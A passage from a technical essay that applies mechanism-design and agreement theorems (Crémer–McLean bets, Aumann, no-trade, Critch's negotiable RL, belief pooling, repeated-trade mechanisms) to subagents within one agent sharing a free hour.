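If the two otherwise split the difference, an honest eager subagent expects to gain 42. If it pretended to be reluctant, it would gain 90 whenever the other is eager, or 72 on average. Pretending therefore gains it an extra 30 before the bet, and a stake of *x* = 10 is enough to remove that incentive. Every good trade then happens, and an honest subagent breaks even on the bet on average. By raising *x* to about 23, a profit-seeking outsider could also charge eager subagents 42 and reluctant ones 2, their entire expected gains.

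Weaker correlation requires larger bets:

| Chance that the types match | Liar's expected loss on the bet | Stake *x* needed | Most that an honest subagent can lose on the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8*x* | 4.4 | 39 |
| 80% | 3*x* | 10 | 40 |
| 60% | 0.5*x* | 40 | 60 |
| 51% | 0.04*x* | 380 | 395 |

At 51%, deterring a lie of the same value would take a stake about 74 times as large as at 80%. But the lie is worth only about half as much at 51%, so *x* rises to 380 in this example. At exactly 50%, no bet can deter the lie, because eager and reluctant subagents agree on the odds.

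### When such bets exist

With more types, each type *t* has a belief π(*t*), which lists the probabilities it assigns to the other's possible types. Crémer and McLean's condition is that no type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of other types:

π(*t*) ∉ co{π(*s*) : *s* ≠ *t*} for every *t*,

where co stands for the convex hull, the set of all such averages. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, set out how the bets follow from this. If π(*t*) lies outside the hull, a plane separates it from the other beliefs, and the plane gives the terms of a bet that costs type *t* nothing on average and costs every other type something. Multiplying the stakes by a large enough number makes the bet worse for a liar than any lie could be good. The designer can then charge type *t* its whole rent.

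Suppose A has a low, a middle and a high type, which put the chance that B is low at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and B has only two types. The middle type's belief is the average of the other two. If a bet is fair to the middle type, the expected gains and losses of the low and high types must cancel out, so they cannot both expect to lose money. If B also has a middle type, A's middle type can bet that B is that type. A's middle type might put the chance of this at 0.6, while A's other types put it at 0.3. A bet that pays 2 if B is the middle type and loses 3 otherwise is then fair to A's middle type, while A's other types expect to lose 1.5 on average.

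The condition holds for almost all priors if A has no more types than B, but the correlation between an agent's parts may be one of the exceptions. Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues point out in *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (2023) that a stronger condition from the 1985 paper often fails when a shared hidden state links the parties. If A and B are linked only by whether a deadline is near, each type of A has a belief on the line between "near" and "far". Only the two types at the ends of the line satisfy even the weaker condition.

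Differences in how much subagents know cause the same problem. A subagent that has not checked the calendar holds an average of the beliefs it might have after checking. *Elicitability* (2025) makes a similar point about an analyst who reports on a statistical model. Crémer and McLean's condition would require the analyst to know the model's parameter exactly, which rules out varying degrees of uncertainty.

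McAfee and Reny's *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (1992) extended the result to continuous types. If no type's belief is an average of other types' beliefs, a designer can offer a finite menu of fees that depend on the other party's report and leave every type with an arbitrarily small gain. For bargaining, they start from rules like Vickrey's, under which A and B each gain the full value of the trade and an outsider pays the extra amount. If trade is worth *G* on average, the outsider pays in *G* but can recover nearly *G* from each subagent.

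The outsider only needs to recover half of this to break even, so efficient trade may be possible even when full extraction is not. One of McAfee and Reny's examples fails the condition. In it, a B with value *t* assigns density 1 + (2*s* − 1)*t* to A having value *s*, so each type's belief is the average of the beliefs of slightly higher and lower types. If B's value is uniform, the outsider puts in about 0.108 on average. One schedule of fees for each subagent can still recover about 0.08 from A and 0.08 from B, which together exceed what the outsider puts in.

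### Who takes the other side

In the two-type case with *x* = 10, an outsider pays out 20 when both subagents are reluctant, which happens 40% of the time. It collects 40 when exactly one is reluctant, which happens 20% of the time. The outsider breaks even on average but needs reserves to cover the payouts.

Without an outsider, A and B could try taking each other's bets. When both are reluctant, each owes the other 10, so the payments cancel. When only one is reluctant, it gains 10 from the trade and pays 40 to the other. A reluctant subagent therefore expects to lose 6 and refuses to join.

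No other rule solves this. Let *y* be the gain that an eager subagent gets when it meets a reluctant one. Honesty pays only if

0.8 · 50 + 0.2*y* ≥ 0.8(100 − *y*),

so *y* must be at least 40, but the trade creates only 20. With independent types, *y* would have to be at least 25. Correlation of this kind makes the problem worse for a pair that must balance its own books. The best they can do is to trade two times out of three when an eager subagent meets a reluctant one, compared with five times out of six when types are independent.

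Correlation in the opposite direction helps. For example, a busy day might raise the value of the hour to both subagents, so that an eager one usually meets a reluctant one. If the types match no more than 40% of the time, a *y* of 20 is enough for A and B to make every good trade without bets.

Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, explain the general difficulty, which is that if B takes the other side of A's bet, B may misreport to make A's honest report look like a lie. They call this a temptation to "rig the lottery". Avoiding it requires a second condition on the prior, *identifiability*. For every suspicious pattern of reports, there must be a subagent that could not have produced it as the only liar, so that this subagent can receive the fines.

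With two parties, only independent priors are identifiable, and those fail Crémer and McLean's condition. So under every prior, efficient trade is impossible for some combination of preferences. With three or more parties, nearly all priors satisfy both conditions if nobody has more types than there are combinations of the others' types. The exception is a group of three with two types each, where 87.5% of priors are identifiable. When both conditions hold, the parties can make every good trade, balance every payment among themselves and share the gain however they like. A and B may therefore gain more from having a third subagent to trade with than they lose from competing with it for the hour.

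*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) finds a similar divide in a model where two parties split a surplus and each privately knows what it would get without a deal. If every combination of types is possible, even a party that sets the rules cannot extract everything from the other, however strongly their types are correlated.

Simple rules also lose some of their guarantees when values are correlated. Dobzinski and Shaulker's *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (2023) measures the value of the item to whoever ends up with it. If B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the pair secures at least 63% of the best possible value under any correlation. But no rule under which honesty is always best for both sides, such as a fixed price, can guarantee any constant share of that value. According to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*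 (2026), this remains true even if such rules can destroy some of the money.

McAfee and Reny also have a rule for two-party trade that balances the budget only on average. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis write it out in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (2013). When trade happens, A receives the value B reported, and B pays less than that. When trade fails, B pays a penalty. If A's and B's values tend to rise together, a B that understates its value expects trade to fail, and so expects to pay the penalty, more often than a B whose value really is that low. In a version for larger markets, about half of the buyers fail to trade, and the loss to each does not shrink as the market grows. An ordinary double auction wastes very little in such markets, so the fully efficient rule may not be worth its risks.

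### Large stakes and early exits

Crémer and McLean doubted that their result described real auctions, and suspected that it depended on bidders who could bear unlimited losses and did not mind risk. If no subagent can lose more than 100 on the bet, the most the hour is worth to anyone, the bet in the two-type case still works as long as the types match at least 55% of the time. Limited means are therefore a minor obstacle when subagents respond strongly to the same events, but become a serious one if their values are only weakly related.

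Risk aversion matters sooner. A reluctant subagent in the 80% case expects to gain only 2 from trade and must accept a one-in-five chance of losing 40 on the bet. If avoiding that risk is worth more than 2 to it, it will refuse. Extra compensation for reluctant subagents would give others more reason to pretend to be reluctant, so the bet would have to grow. Subagents that use computation or influence as currency may well be risk-averse, because losing most of their supply could hurt them more than doubling it would help.

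Subagents might also collude. At a match probability of 51%, A and B could both claim reluctance every time and collect 760 from whoever takes the bets, while honest trade would bring them about 35 on average. At 80%, colluding this way would bring them only 20, compared with 44 from honest trade. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, describes results by Robert and by Laffont and Martimort that fit this pattern. When subagents have limited means, are risk averse or can collude, a slight correlation is no longer enough to eliminate their rents, and subagents with nearly independent values keep nearly the rents they would have with independent ones.

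Inside an agent, leaks are probably a greater danger than conspiracies. If a reluctant A learns that B is eager, it knows it will lose 40 on the bet and gain only 10 from the trade, so it will leave if it can. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general when parties may refuse after everything is known. The subagents therefore have to commit themselves, but they can do so after learning their own values. This is easier than committing under the expected-externality mechanism, and even a subagent that has always had the same tastes can do it.

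### Beliefs that are uncertain or uninformative

The odds must also fit the subagents' beliefs. Lopomo and colleagues consider a designer who knows each belief only approximately, so that a share ε of it could be anything. Full extraction is still possible when ε is small, but not when it is large. In the two-type case, the possible beliefs of eager and reluctant subagents begin to overlap when ε reaches 37.5% if the types match 80% of the time, but at about 2% if they match 51% of the time.

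Even a tolerable error costs money. If ε is 10%, a reluctant subagent may put the chance of a match as low as 72%, and it will accept a bet for *x* only if it risks no more than 2.57*x*. If the true chance is 80%, it then gains 0.29*x* on average, which someone has to pay. Ollár and Penta (2025), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, reach a similar conclusion for a much wider class of problems. A designer who knows only how the average of what a party expects about the others changes with that party's type can give the parties an incentive to be honest under any decision rule. Rents usually remain, but they shrink as the designer learns more about beliefs. Subagents could accept some rents, since their aim is to trade efficiently, but they still have to fund them.

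Neeman's own objection applies even if the subagents are rich, risk-neutral, honest with outsiders and certain of the odds. A bet can separate two types only if they have different beliefs, and two types with different preferences may have the same beliefs. In his example, two people decide whether to provide something that costs between 2/3 and 1, and each values it at 0 or 1. If their values are independent, each tries to leave the cost to the other. If their types match two thirds of the time, bets solve the problem. Neeman then adds a type that values the thing at 0 but has the beliefs of someone who values it at 1. Bets still reveal what everyone believes, but when both people hold the more optimistic belief, their values are independent given that belief, so each again tries to leave the cost to the other.

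How much this matters for subagents depends on where their private information comes from. A's value for the hour might reflect both a deadline that also affects B and a taste for finishing reports that has nothing to do with B. Bets can reveal what A knows about the deadline, but the original theorem still applies to any remaining uncertainty about the taste. It also applies to uncertainty about calculations that only A has made. This objection is stronger than the one about the size of the stakes, because a richer or more patient agent would still face it. It weakens as the remaining uncertainty shrinks, though, and in Neeman's example the loss disappears as the added type becomes rare.

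Economists disagree about whether beliefs normally reveal preferences. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that priors under which they do are exceptional. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* replies that such priors are typical, in a different mathematical sense, when parties form their beliefs by conditioning on their information and those beliefs cover a rich enough set of things. Neither result settles whether, in a particular agent, everything that changes A's value also changes A's expectations about B.

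All of these bets need a currency, and without one, correlation can do harm. Kattwinkel and colleagues study a decision-maker choosing between two options when each party always wants a different one, as when A and B both want the hour. Suppose each subagent privately sees a signal of +1 or −1, and the agent does best by giving A the hour when the signals match and B the hour when they differ. If the signals are independent and both values are equally likely, A has a 50% chance of the hour whichever value a subagent reports, so neither subagent has a reason to lie. If the signals are even slightly correlated, one of the two can improve its chances by lying, and the only incentive-compatible rules are those that ignore their reports.

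## Common priors, agreement and the refusal to bet

Subagents can also disagree about facts. Suppose A and B both want the agent to spend its free hour on a report if nobody phones, and to go for a walk otherwise. If A thinks a call is unlikely and B expects one, they favour different plans even though they want the same thing. Evidence about the phone could settle this dispute, but it would not change how much a subagent likes walking. They have no reason to mislead each other, so they can say what they think. If they started from the same prior, they cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion.

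### Why known disagreement cannot last

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if A and B have the same prior, and it is *common knowledge* that A now gives some event *E* a probability of *p* and B gives it *q*, then *p* equals *q*. An event is common knowledge between A and B if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

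The proof takes an average in two ways. Let *C* be the set of all possibilities that A and B's common knowledge leaves open. A's private information divides *C* into groups, one for each thing A might have learned. A must assign *E* the probability *p* in every one of these groups, or A's opinion would not be common knowledge. The average over the groups is therefore also *p*, and this average is just the prior probability of *E* given *C*. B's information divides *C* differently, but the same reasoning applies, so

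*p* = P(*E* | *C*) = *q*.

The last step needs the common prior, because A and B must use the same P. Exact common knowledge is a strong condition, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the theorem to parties with only approximate common knowledge.

### Talking until they agree

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two parties can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current probabilities, with each revising its own after hearing the other's. The process always ends in agreement if there are only finitely many things each party might have learned.

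For example, suppose a call will come in one of nine equally likely time slots, and the free hour covers slots 3 and 4. A has learned whether the call comes in slots 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B has learned whether it comes in slots 1–4, in slots 5–8 or in slot 9. Each knows what kind of thing the other has learned. If the call is actually due in slot 1, their announcements of the chance that it interrupts the hour go as follows:

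| Announcement | What the listener can rule out |
|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | Slots 7–9, because A would have announced 0 |
| B: 1/2 | Slots 5 and 6, because B would have announced 0 |
| A: 1/3 | Slot 4, because A would now have announced 1 |
| B: 1/3 | Nothing more, and they agree |

A changes B's mind by repeating itself. B learns from the repetition that even B's own announcement gave A no reason to revise.

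Such a conversation need not be long, even if the parties know a great deal. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two parties with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. To agree to within 0.1 with probability at least 0.9, they need at most 1,000 messages.

The proof relies on a surprising property of such conversations. If B announces 5% and A replies with 90%, A should expect B's next estimate to be 90% on average. Let *x* be the estimate A announces and *y* the estimate B forms after hearing it. Since *x* is the average of the values *y* might take,

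E[*y*²] = E[*x*²] + E[(*y* − *x*)²].

As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so this average cannot exceed 1, and the disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

A conversation with few messages can still require a lot of computation. Aaronson shows that parties with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation, but the work grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson does not consider this practical.

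In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) require much less of the parties. Each party needs only *conversation calibration*: its predictions must be right on average given its own current prediction and the other's latest one. For instance, if A says 70% after B has said 40%, the event should happen on 70% of such days. A party can learn to meet this condition from its record of past predictions, without any prior. If both parties meet it over enough days, they agree within Aaronson's number of messages on all but a fraction δ of the days. This suits subagents that repeatedly face the same kind of question and find out the answers.

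Parties can agree without having used everything they know. Suppose a phone rings only if exactly one of two colleagues is at work, and each is as likely to be at work as not. A knows whether the first is at work, and B knows whether the second is. Both announce a probability of 1/2 that the phone will ring, so they agree, although together they could have worked out whether it will. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If the second colleague were at work 51% of the time, A would announce either 49% or 51%, and B could infer everything A knows. But this works only if A announces an exact number and B can trust that it is exact.

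*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta et al., 2025) identifies a condition under which agreement makes good use of both parties' information. The condition is that whenever some prediction based on both parties' information beats a constant guess, some prediction based on only one party's information also beats it, at least slightly. The example of the two colleagues fails this condition, because knowing about only one of them doesn't help at all. Even without the condition, two Bayesians who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both parties' information.

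In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on language models. Two copies of a model each saw half the cells of a maze and took turns sending messages about the next move. Stating probabilities worked little or no better than just naming a move. When the researchers trained a small network to correct the stated probabilities, the share of mazes solved after four rounds at least doubled. Part of this gain came from the fact that the right move was down or right 97% of the time, rather than from better communication. For GPT-5.4-nano, a rule that just overruled predictions of up or left did about as well as the network.

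Passing on their full responses did not help GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini either. They solved almost no mazes, though GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% when it saw the whole maze. Two subagents with exactly the same goal can therefore fail to act as a single agent, even when neither has a reason to hide information.

### Why nobody accepts the bet

Before A and B talk, both seem able to profit from their disagreement. A puts the chance of an interruption at 1/3 and B at 1/2. If B paid A 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the call interrupts the hour, each would expect to gain.

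But each should consider why the other is willing to trade. B wants the ticket only if it has learned that the call comes in slots 1–4. If A had learned that the call comes in slots 4–6, it would conclude that the call comes in slot 4 and refuse to sell. So if A wants to sell, it must have learned that the call comes in slots 1–3, and the ticket is worth only 1/3 to B as well. B therefore refuses to pay 0.4.

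Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this result, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. If parties share a prior and start from an efficient allocation, private information alone cannot make it common knowledge that they all want to trade. For bets, the proof is similar to Aumann's. Suppose it were common knowledge that A and B both expected to gain. Then A's expected gain, averaged over *C*, would be positive, and so would B's. But whatever one wins the other loses, so the two averages must add up to zero.

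The pair lose nothing by refusing this bet, because the ticket would only have moved money from one to the other. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is about real gains, such as the 0.2 that A and B lose when they value the hour at 0.4 and 0.6 and fail to trade. Someone who knew everything that A and B know could recover that 0.2. An observer who saw only that A and B had turned down an offer could not tell whether they had lost a real gain or refused a bet.

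The argument depends on an efficient starting point. In an earlier example, only A knew the hour's quality, and the hour was always worth 0.2 more to B than to A. A's willingness to sell was again bad news for B, but B's suspicion could block a trade that would have benefited both.

The theorem is also a problem for Ngo's proposal that subagents combine their predictions through an internal prediction market. Subagents that share a prior and care only about their winnings would have no reason to trade, so somebody would have to subsidise the market.

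### Whether subagents share a prior

Parts of one agent seem more likely than two people to share a prior, because the same training process shaped them, often on a single stream of data. Aumann's theorem allows them to receive different inputs, as long as they would have the same beliefs if they had the same information.

Specialisation is a more serious problem. If training taught A mostly about calendars and B mostly about phone calls, we could in principle count what they learned as information too. But a trained network generally keeps no record of the examples that shaped it. A can neither report nor set aside what it learned, so in practice A and B will behave as if they had different priors. They may also reach different conclusions from the same evidence because each has worked out only some of what follows from it.

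Such differences can be large in systems built from several language models. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), models gave probabilities of 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24 to three mutually exclusive results of the 2026 New York governor's race, 1.33 in all. An agent that bought a ticket on each result at those prices would pay 1.33 and get back at most 1. Disagreement about facts can thus expose an agent to a sure loss if its parts bet without consulting each other. However, the models made these estimates separately, and their estimates might have been closer if they had communicated.

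Even a long argument between two parts would not prove that they have different priors. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that someone who has only the transcript can never rule out that a finite series of alternating opinions came from two Bayesians on their way to agreement.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that rational parties need a special reason to keep different priors. Hanson imagines each party before it received its prior, when it could have had beliefs about how everyone's priors would arise. Hanson calls these beliefs a *pre-prior*. Under a condition he calls *pre-rationality*, A's prior for any event must equal what A's pre-prior would give after A learned which priors everyone had received:

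*q*_A(*E* | *p*_A, *p*_B) = *p*_A(*E*).

Suppose random starting weights led A to give a phone call a probability of 30% and B to give it 60%. If A accepts that the reverse was just as likely, whether or not the phone was going to ring, then swapping the two priors should leave the left-hand side unchanged but raise the right-hand side from 30% to 60%. To keep its prior, A has to believe that the process that created this prior made it track phone calls, and that B's prior tracks them only to the extent that it varies with A's.

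In Hanson's example, two astronomers who disagree about the size of the universe cannot both attribute the disagreement to their genes. Subagents from one training run would find it even harder to dispute their origins. If training did make B a better judge of phone calls, A should recognise this and defer to B, so they would again agree.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument interesting but not clearly right. One objection is that all reasoning must start from some prior. A party that gave up its prior because the prior had a history would have nothing left to judge that history with. Hanson's condition also describes ideally consistent parties, and a training process that rewards good performance need not produce them.

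Parties with different priors can still reach agreement, but it may take far longer. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) gives a procedure for two such parties in which the number of messages grows in proportion to *D* + 1/(ε²δ²), where *D* is the number of possible states of the world. If the question depends on thirty yes-or-no facts, *D* is more than a billion.

### Staking influence on predictions

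If A and B have different priors and still disagree after talking, each can expect to profit from a bet. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two players who jointly choose a policy for a machine. In one example, a robot will divide a cake between the players, here A and B. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. A is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and B is 90% sure that it will look green.

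Each subagent gets a utility of 20 if the robot always halves the cake, but expects 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to A when it sees red and to B when it sees green. No fixed weighting of the two utilities produces this second policy. With a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on A, the robot halves the cake whatever it sees, and with a weight outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same subagent.

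Critch proves that a policy is on the Pareto frontier, by the players' own estimates, only if it maximises

*w*_A P_A(*o*) E_A[*U*_A] + *w*_B P_B(*o*) E_B[*U*_B]

at every step. Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the initial weights, and P_A(*o*) is the probability A would have given to what the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. The policy uses each subagent's own beliefs to judge what is good for that subagent, and it gives more weight to whichever one predicted better. If A and B start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the weights become 9 to 1 in A's favour.

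Small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose A puts the chance of a call at 60% each day and B puts it at 50%, and calls come on 60 of the next 100 days. The ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, so A's share of the weight rises from 50% to 88%.

The gain from such a bet is less solid than the gain from giving the hour to whoever values it more. A expects 27 from the cake bet, but by A's beliefs B should expect only 3. Whatever the true chance of red, the bet yields 30 in total, while halving the cake yields 40. Both players can expect to do better only because at least one of them is wrong. If they could settle their disagreement by talking, they would no longer want the bet, so subagents should exchange what they know before they bet their influence.

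Critch assumes that they have done this, and that each knows the other's remaining beliefs. If A's beliefs are private, the haggling over the hour starts again. A could claim to be only 60% sure of red. The bet would then seem worth 18 to A, less than half the cake is worth to A, so B would have to offer more, perhaps by agreeing to share the cake on a quarter of the occasions when the robot sees green. B would still expect 24.75, and A would really expect 27.5. Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs and utilities among the problems the theorem leaves open. The loser of the bet will also want to withdraw, so the policy has to be binding.

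If they adopt such a policy, the whole counts as an expected-utility maximiser in one sense. Critch's proof uses an imaginary weighted coin toss at the start, which decides whether the world works as A believes and A's utility matters, or works as B believes and B's utility matters. A policy is on the Pareto frontier exactly when it is the best policy for some weighting of the coin. The composite agent then has one prior and one utility function, and A and B don't need the shared beliefs that the pizza contract required.

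No coin was actually tossed, but in this description evidence about the colour of the cake is also evidence about whose goals are correct. An observer could not explain the robot's choices by ordinary beliefs and a fixed utility for each division of the cake, and might conclude that its values had drifted. Critch suggests that a person who worked this way might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions. If A and B have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the policy maximises Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

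### Pooling beliefs that are also goals

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats beliefs and goals as the same thing. It represents a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what the subagent predicts and what it favours. The subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses this measure because language models are usually trained to maximise the log-probability they give to text.

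They compare two ways of combining subagents. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, after raising each to the power of its subagent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose A and B have equal weights and three options:

| | Report | Nap | Walk | A's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 9% | 90% | 1% | −0.36 |
| B alone | 1% | 90% | 9% | −0.53 |
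| Linear pool | 5% | 90% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3% | 94% | 3% | −0.32 |

The logarithmic pool strengthens the option they both favour, so A gains, and by symmetry B does too. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling, which they compare to choosing a dictator at random, can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling has the same limit when there are only two outcomes and two subagents with different distributions. A dispute over who gets the hour has just two outcomes, so pooling would not resolve it.

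The gains also depend on what a subagent would do alone. Lee and colleagues assume that it would pick outcomes at random according to its own distribution. If A could choose its favourite outcome every time, it would take the nap and get −0.11, which is better than the pool offers. To form the pool, someone also has to know each subagent's true distribution, which a subagent may have reason to misstate if the distribution also expresses what it wants.

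## Repeated dealings among long-lived subagents

Even when A and B agree about the facts, they still have to decide who gets the hour. As subagents of the same agent, they will face this question many times. Repetition makes it possible to limit how often each claims to care a great deal, and it means both have future deals they could lose.

### A limited number of strong claims

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, use repetition instead of money. They link many decisions of the same kind and let each party report each value only as often as the prior predicts.

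Suppose A and B have equal rights to a series of hours. Each hour is worth either 0.75 or 0.25 to each of them, with equal probability, and the values are independent. If they settle each hour separately and have no currency, both always claim to value it at 0.75. A coin toss then decides who gets the hour, which is worth 0.5 on average to the winner. If every hour went to the subagent that valued it more, the average would be 0.625.

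The subagents can instead divide two hours at once, with each marking exactly one hour as important. If only one subagent marks an hour, it gets that hour. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. Marking an hour raises A's chance of getting it by 50 percentage points, whatever B does, so A does best to mark the hour it values more. If A values both hours equally, it has to mark one at random, which causes the remaining mistakes. An hour is now worth 0.5625 on average, so linking two decisions recovers half of the loss. In an extended version of the paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) find that linking two votes also halves the chance of a mistake.

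With *K* hours, each subagent marks half of them. A has to misreport only if the number of hours it values at 0.75 differs from *K*/2, and this difference becomes small relative to *K* as *K* grows. The share of the loss that remains is

C(*K*, *K*/2) / 2^*K*,

which is the chance that *K* coin tosses give equal numbers of heads and tails.

| Hours linked | Average value of an hour | Share of the loss that remains |
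|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.563 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.578 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.594 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.615 | 8% |

Neither subagent has a reason to refuse, even after learning all its values, because it could mark hours at random and get half of them on average, as it would from coin tosses.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that such quotas work for any decision rule that is efficient ex ante, and that the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*K*. According to *A note on linked bargaining*, a richer set of reports makes the loss shrink exponentially when two parties trade. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original limit on how many reports may be false, but the share of false reports still approaches zero as *K* grows.

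Quotas also help when A owns all the hours and B has to buy them. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, the seller's values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the buyer's are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each party must report each of its values equally often. The price is the midpoint of the two reports. Suppose A has one hour worth 0.3 and another worth 0.7, and swaps their reports. Its average income stays the same, because B's reports follow the same pattern for both hours. But a report of 0.3 leads to a sale 80% of the time and a report of 0.7 only 40% of the time, so A sells the more valuable hour more often and the less valuable one less often. It loses 0.16 on average, which is the 0.4 difference in value multiplied by the 0.4 difference in the probability of a sale.

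An unlucky A might value every hour at 0.7 or more and still have to report low values for most of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let either party cancel the whole set of trades, but not individual trades, once the reports are in. With many hours, such bad luck is rare enough that the option reduces efficiency very little.

If the hours come up one at a time, the subagents must also be patient. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of gain tomorrow. In the two-hour case, suppose A values today's hour at 0.25 and expects tomorrow's to be worth 0.5. A saves its mark for tomorrow only if 0.5δ ≥ 0.25, which means δ ≥ 1/2. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that sufficiently patient parties get arbitrarily close to the efficient result over a long enough series.

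### Paying to keep trading

If A and B do have a currency, the prospect of future trade can make them willing to make the payments that efficient rules require. *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations* (Athey and Miller, 2007) studies a buyer and a seller who draw new, independent values every day. Either can leave at any time, even after hearing the other's report, and reporting honestly must be each one's best choice whatever the other reports.

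Vickrey's rules give each subagent 1/6 a day on average and cost an outsider the same amount, which it could recover through a daily fee of 1/12 from each. In a one-off bargain, some types would refuse to pay this fee. In a repeated one, refusing also ends all later trade. Each future day is worth 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 to A on average, so A pays even on a day when it gains nothing from trade if

(1/12) · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/12,

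which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

The budget balances only on average, though. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, the outsider collects about 0.17 and pays out 0.8. Its cumulative losses or profits will eventually exceed any fixed limit, so either the outsider or the subagents will run out of money.

Without an outsider, payments must balance every day, and Athey and Miller show that full efficiency is then impossible however patient the parties are. In the hour example, A and B can do no better than the fixed price of 1/2, which captures 75% of the possible gain. This result assumes that honesty must be each party's best choice whatever the other reports. If honesty only has to be best on average, sufficiently patient parties can trade efficiently and balance their payments every day.

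An account with a limited balance also recovers most of the gain. When the balance is low, A and B accept less efficient trades that cannot reduce it further. When it is high, they skip trading for a day and withdraw money. Athey and Miller calculate that this arrangement secures 90.1% of the gain when δ is 0.67 and 98.9% when δ is 0.95. Inside an agent, a third subagent with modest reserves could hold the account, as long as A and B don't collude to keep it empty.

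Values often persist from one day to the next, which creates a new reason to lie. Under the expected-externality mechanism, B's payment depends on what B's report is expected to cost A, so A can influence tomorrow's expectation by lying today. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, solve this problem with their balanced team mechanism. Each party receives any change its report makes to the others' expected present and future gains, and the others pay for it. An honest party's reports change these expectations by zero on average, so the others cannot profit by manipulating what that party receives.

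*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) instead charges each party for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose three subagents each need the agent's attention for one day, for tasks worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The most valuable task goes first and delays the other two by a day, so its owner pays 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.087. The owner of the second task pays 0.03, and the owner of the last pays nothing. In a one-off auction for a single day, the winner would pay 0.6.

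Everyone is willing to stay in this mechanism, however impatient they are, but a party that leaves cannot veto what the others do next. If A left, B would take the hour. The payments go to whoever runs the mechanism. In the hour example, the winner values the hour at 2/3 on average and pays the loser's value, which averages 1/3, so A and B together keep only 1/3 per hour. They would get 1/2 per hour if A kept every hour, so an A that owned the hours would refuse to join.

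| Mechanism | What is hidden | Patience needed | Who may leave | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Sonnenschein | Independent values for many decisions | High, if decisions come in sequence | Either party, from the whole set | No money needed |
| Athey and Miller | A new value each day | δ of at least 1/2 | Either party, on any day | Balances on average |
| Athey and Segal | Values that may carry over | None if nobody can leave, otherwise high | Anyone, if all are patient and values keep changing | Balances every day |
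| Bergemann and Välimäki | Values that may carry over | None | Anyone, but without a veto | Leaves a surplus |

### When values hardly change

All of the good news for owners who can walk away depends on values that change. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, find exactly how much change two traders need. Let *G* be the average daily gain if every good trade happens, with later days discounted. Let *G*_A be the average daily gain that the worst-placed type of A expects on the first day, and *G*_B the same for B. Efficient trade without a subsidy is possible if and only if

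*G*_A + *G*_B ≥ *G*.

The reason is the same as for the daily fee. An outsider has to recover a subsidy of *G*, and the worst-placed A would pay at most *G*_A to join, while the worst-placed B would pay at most *G*_B.

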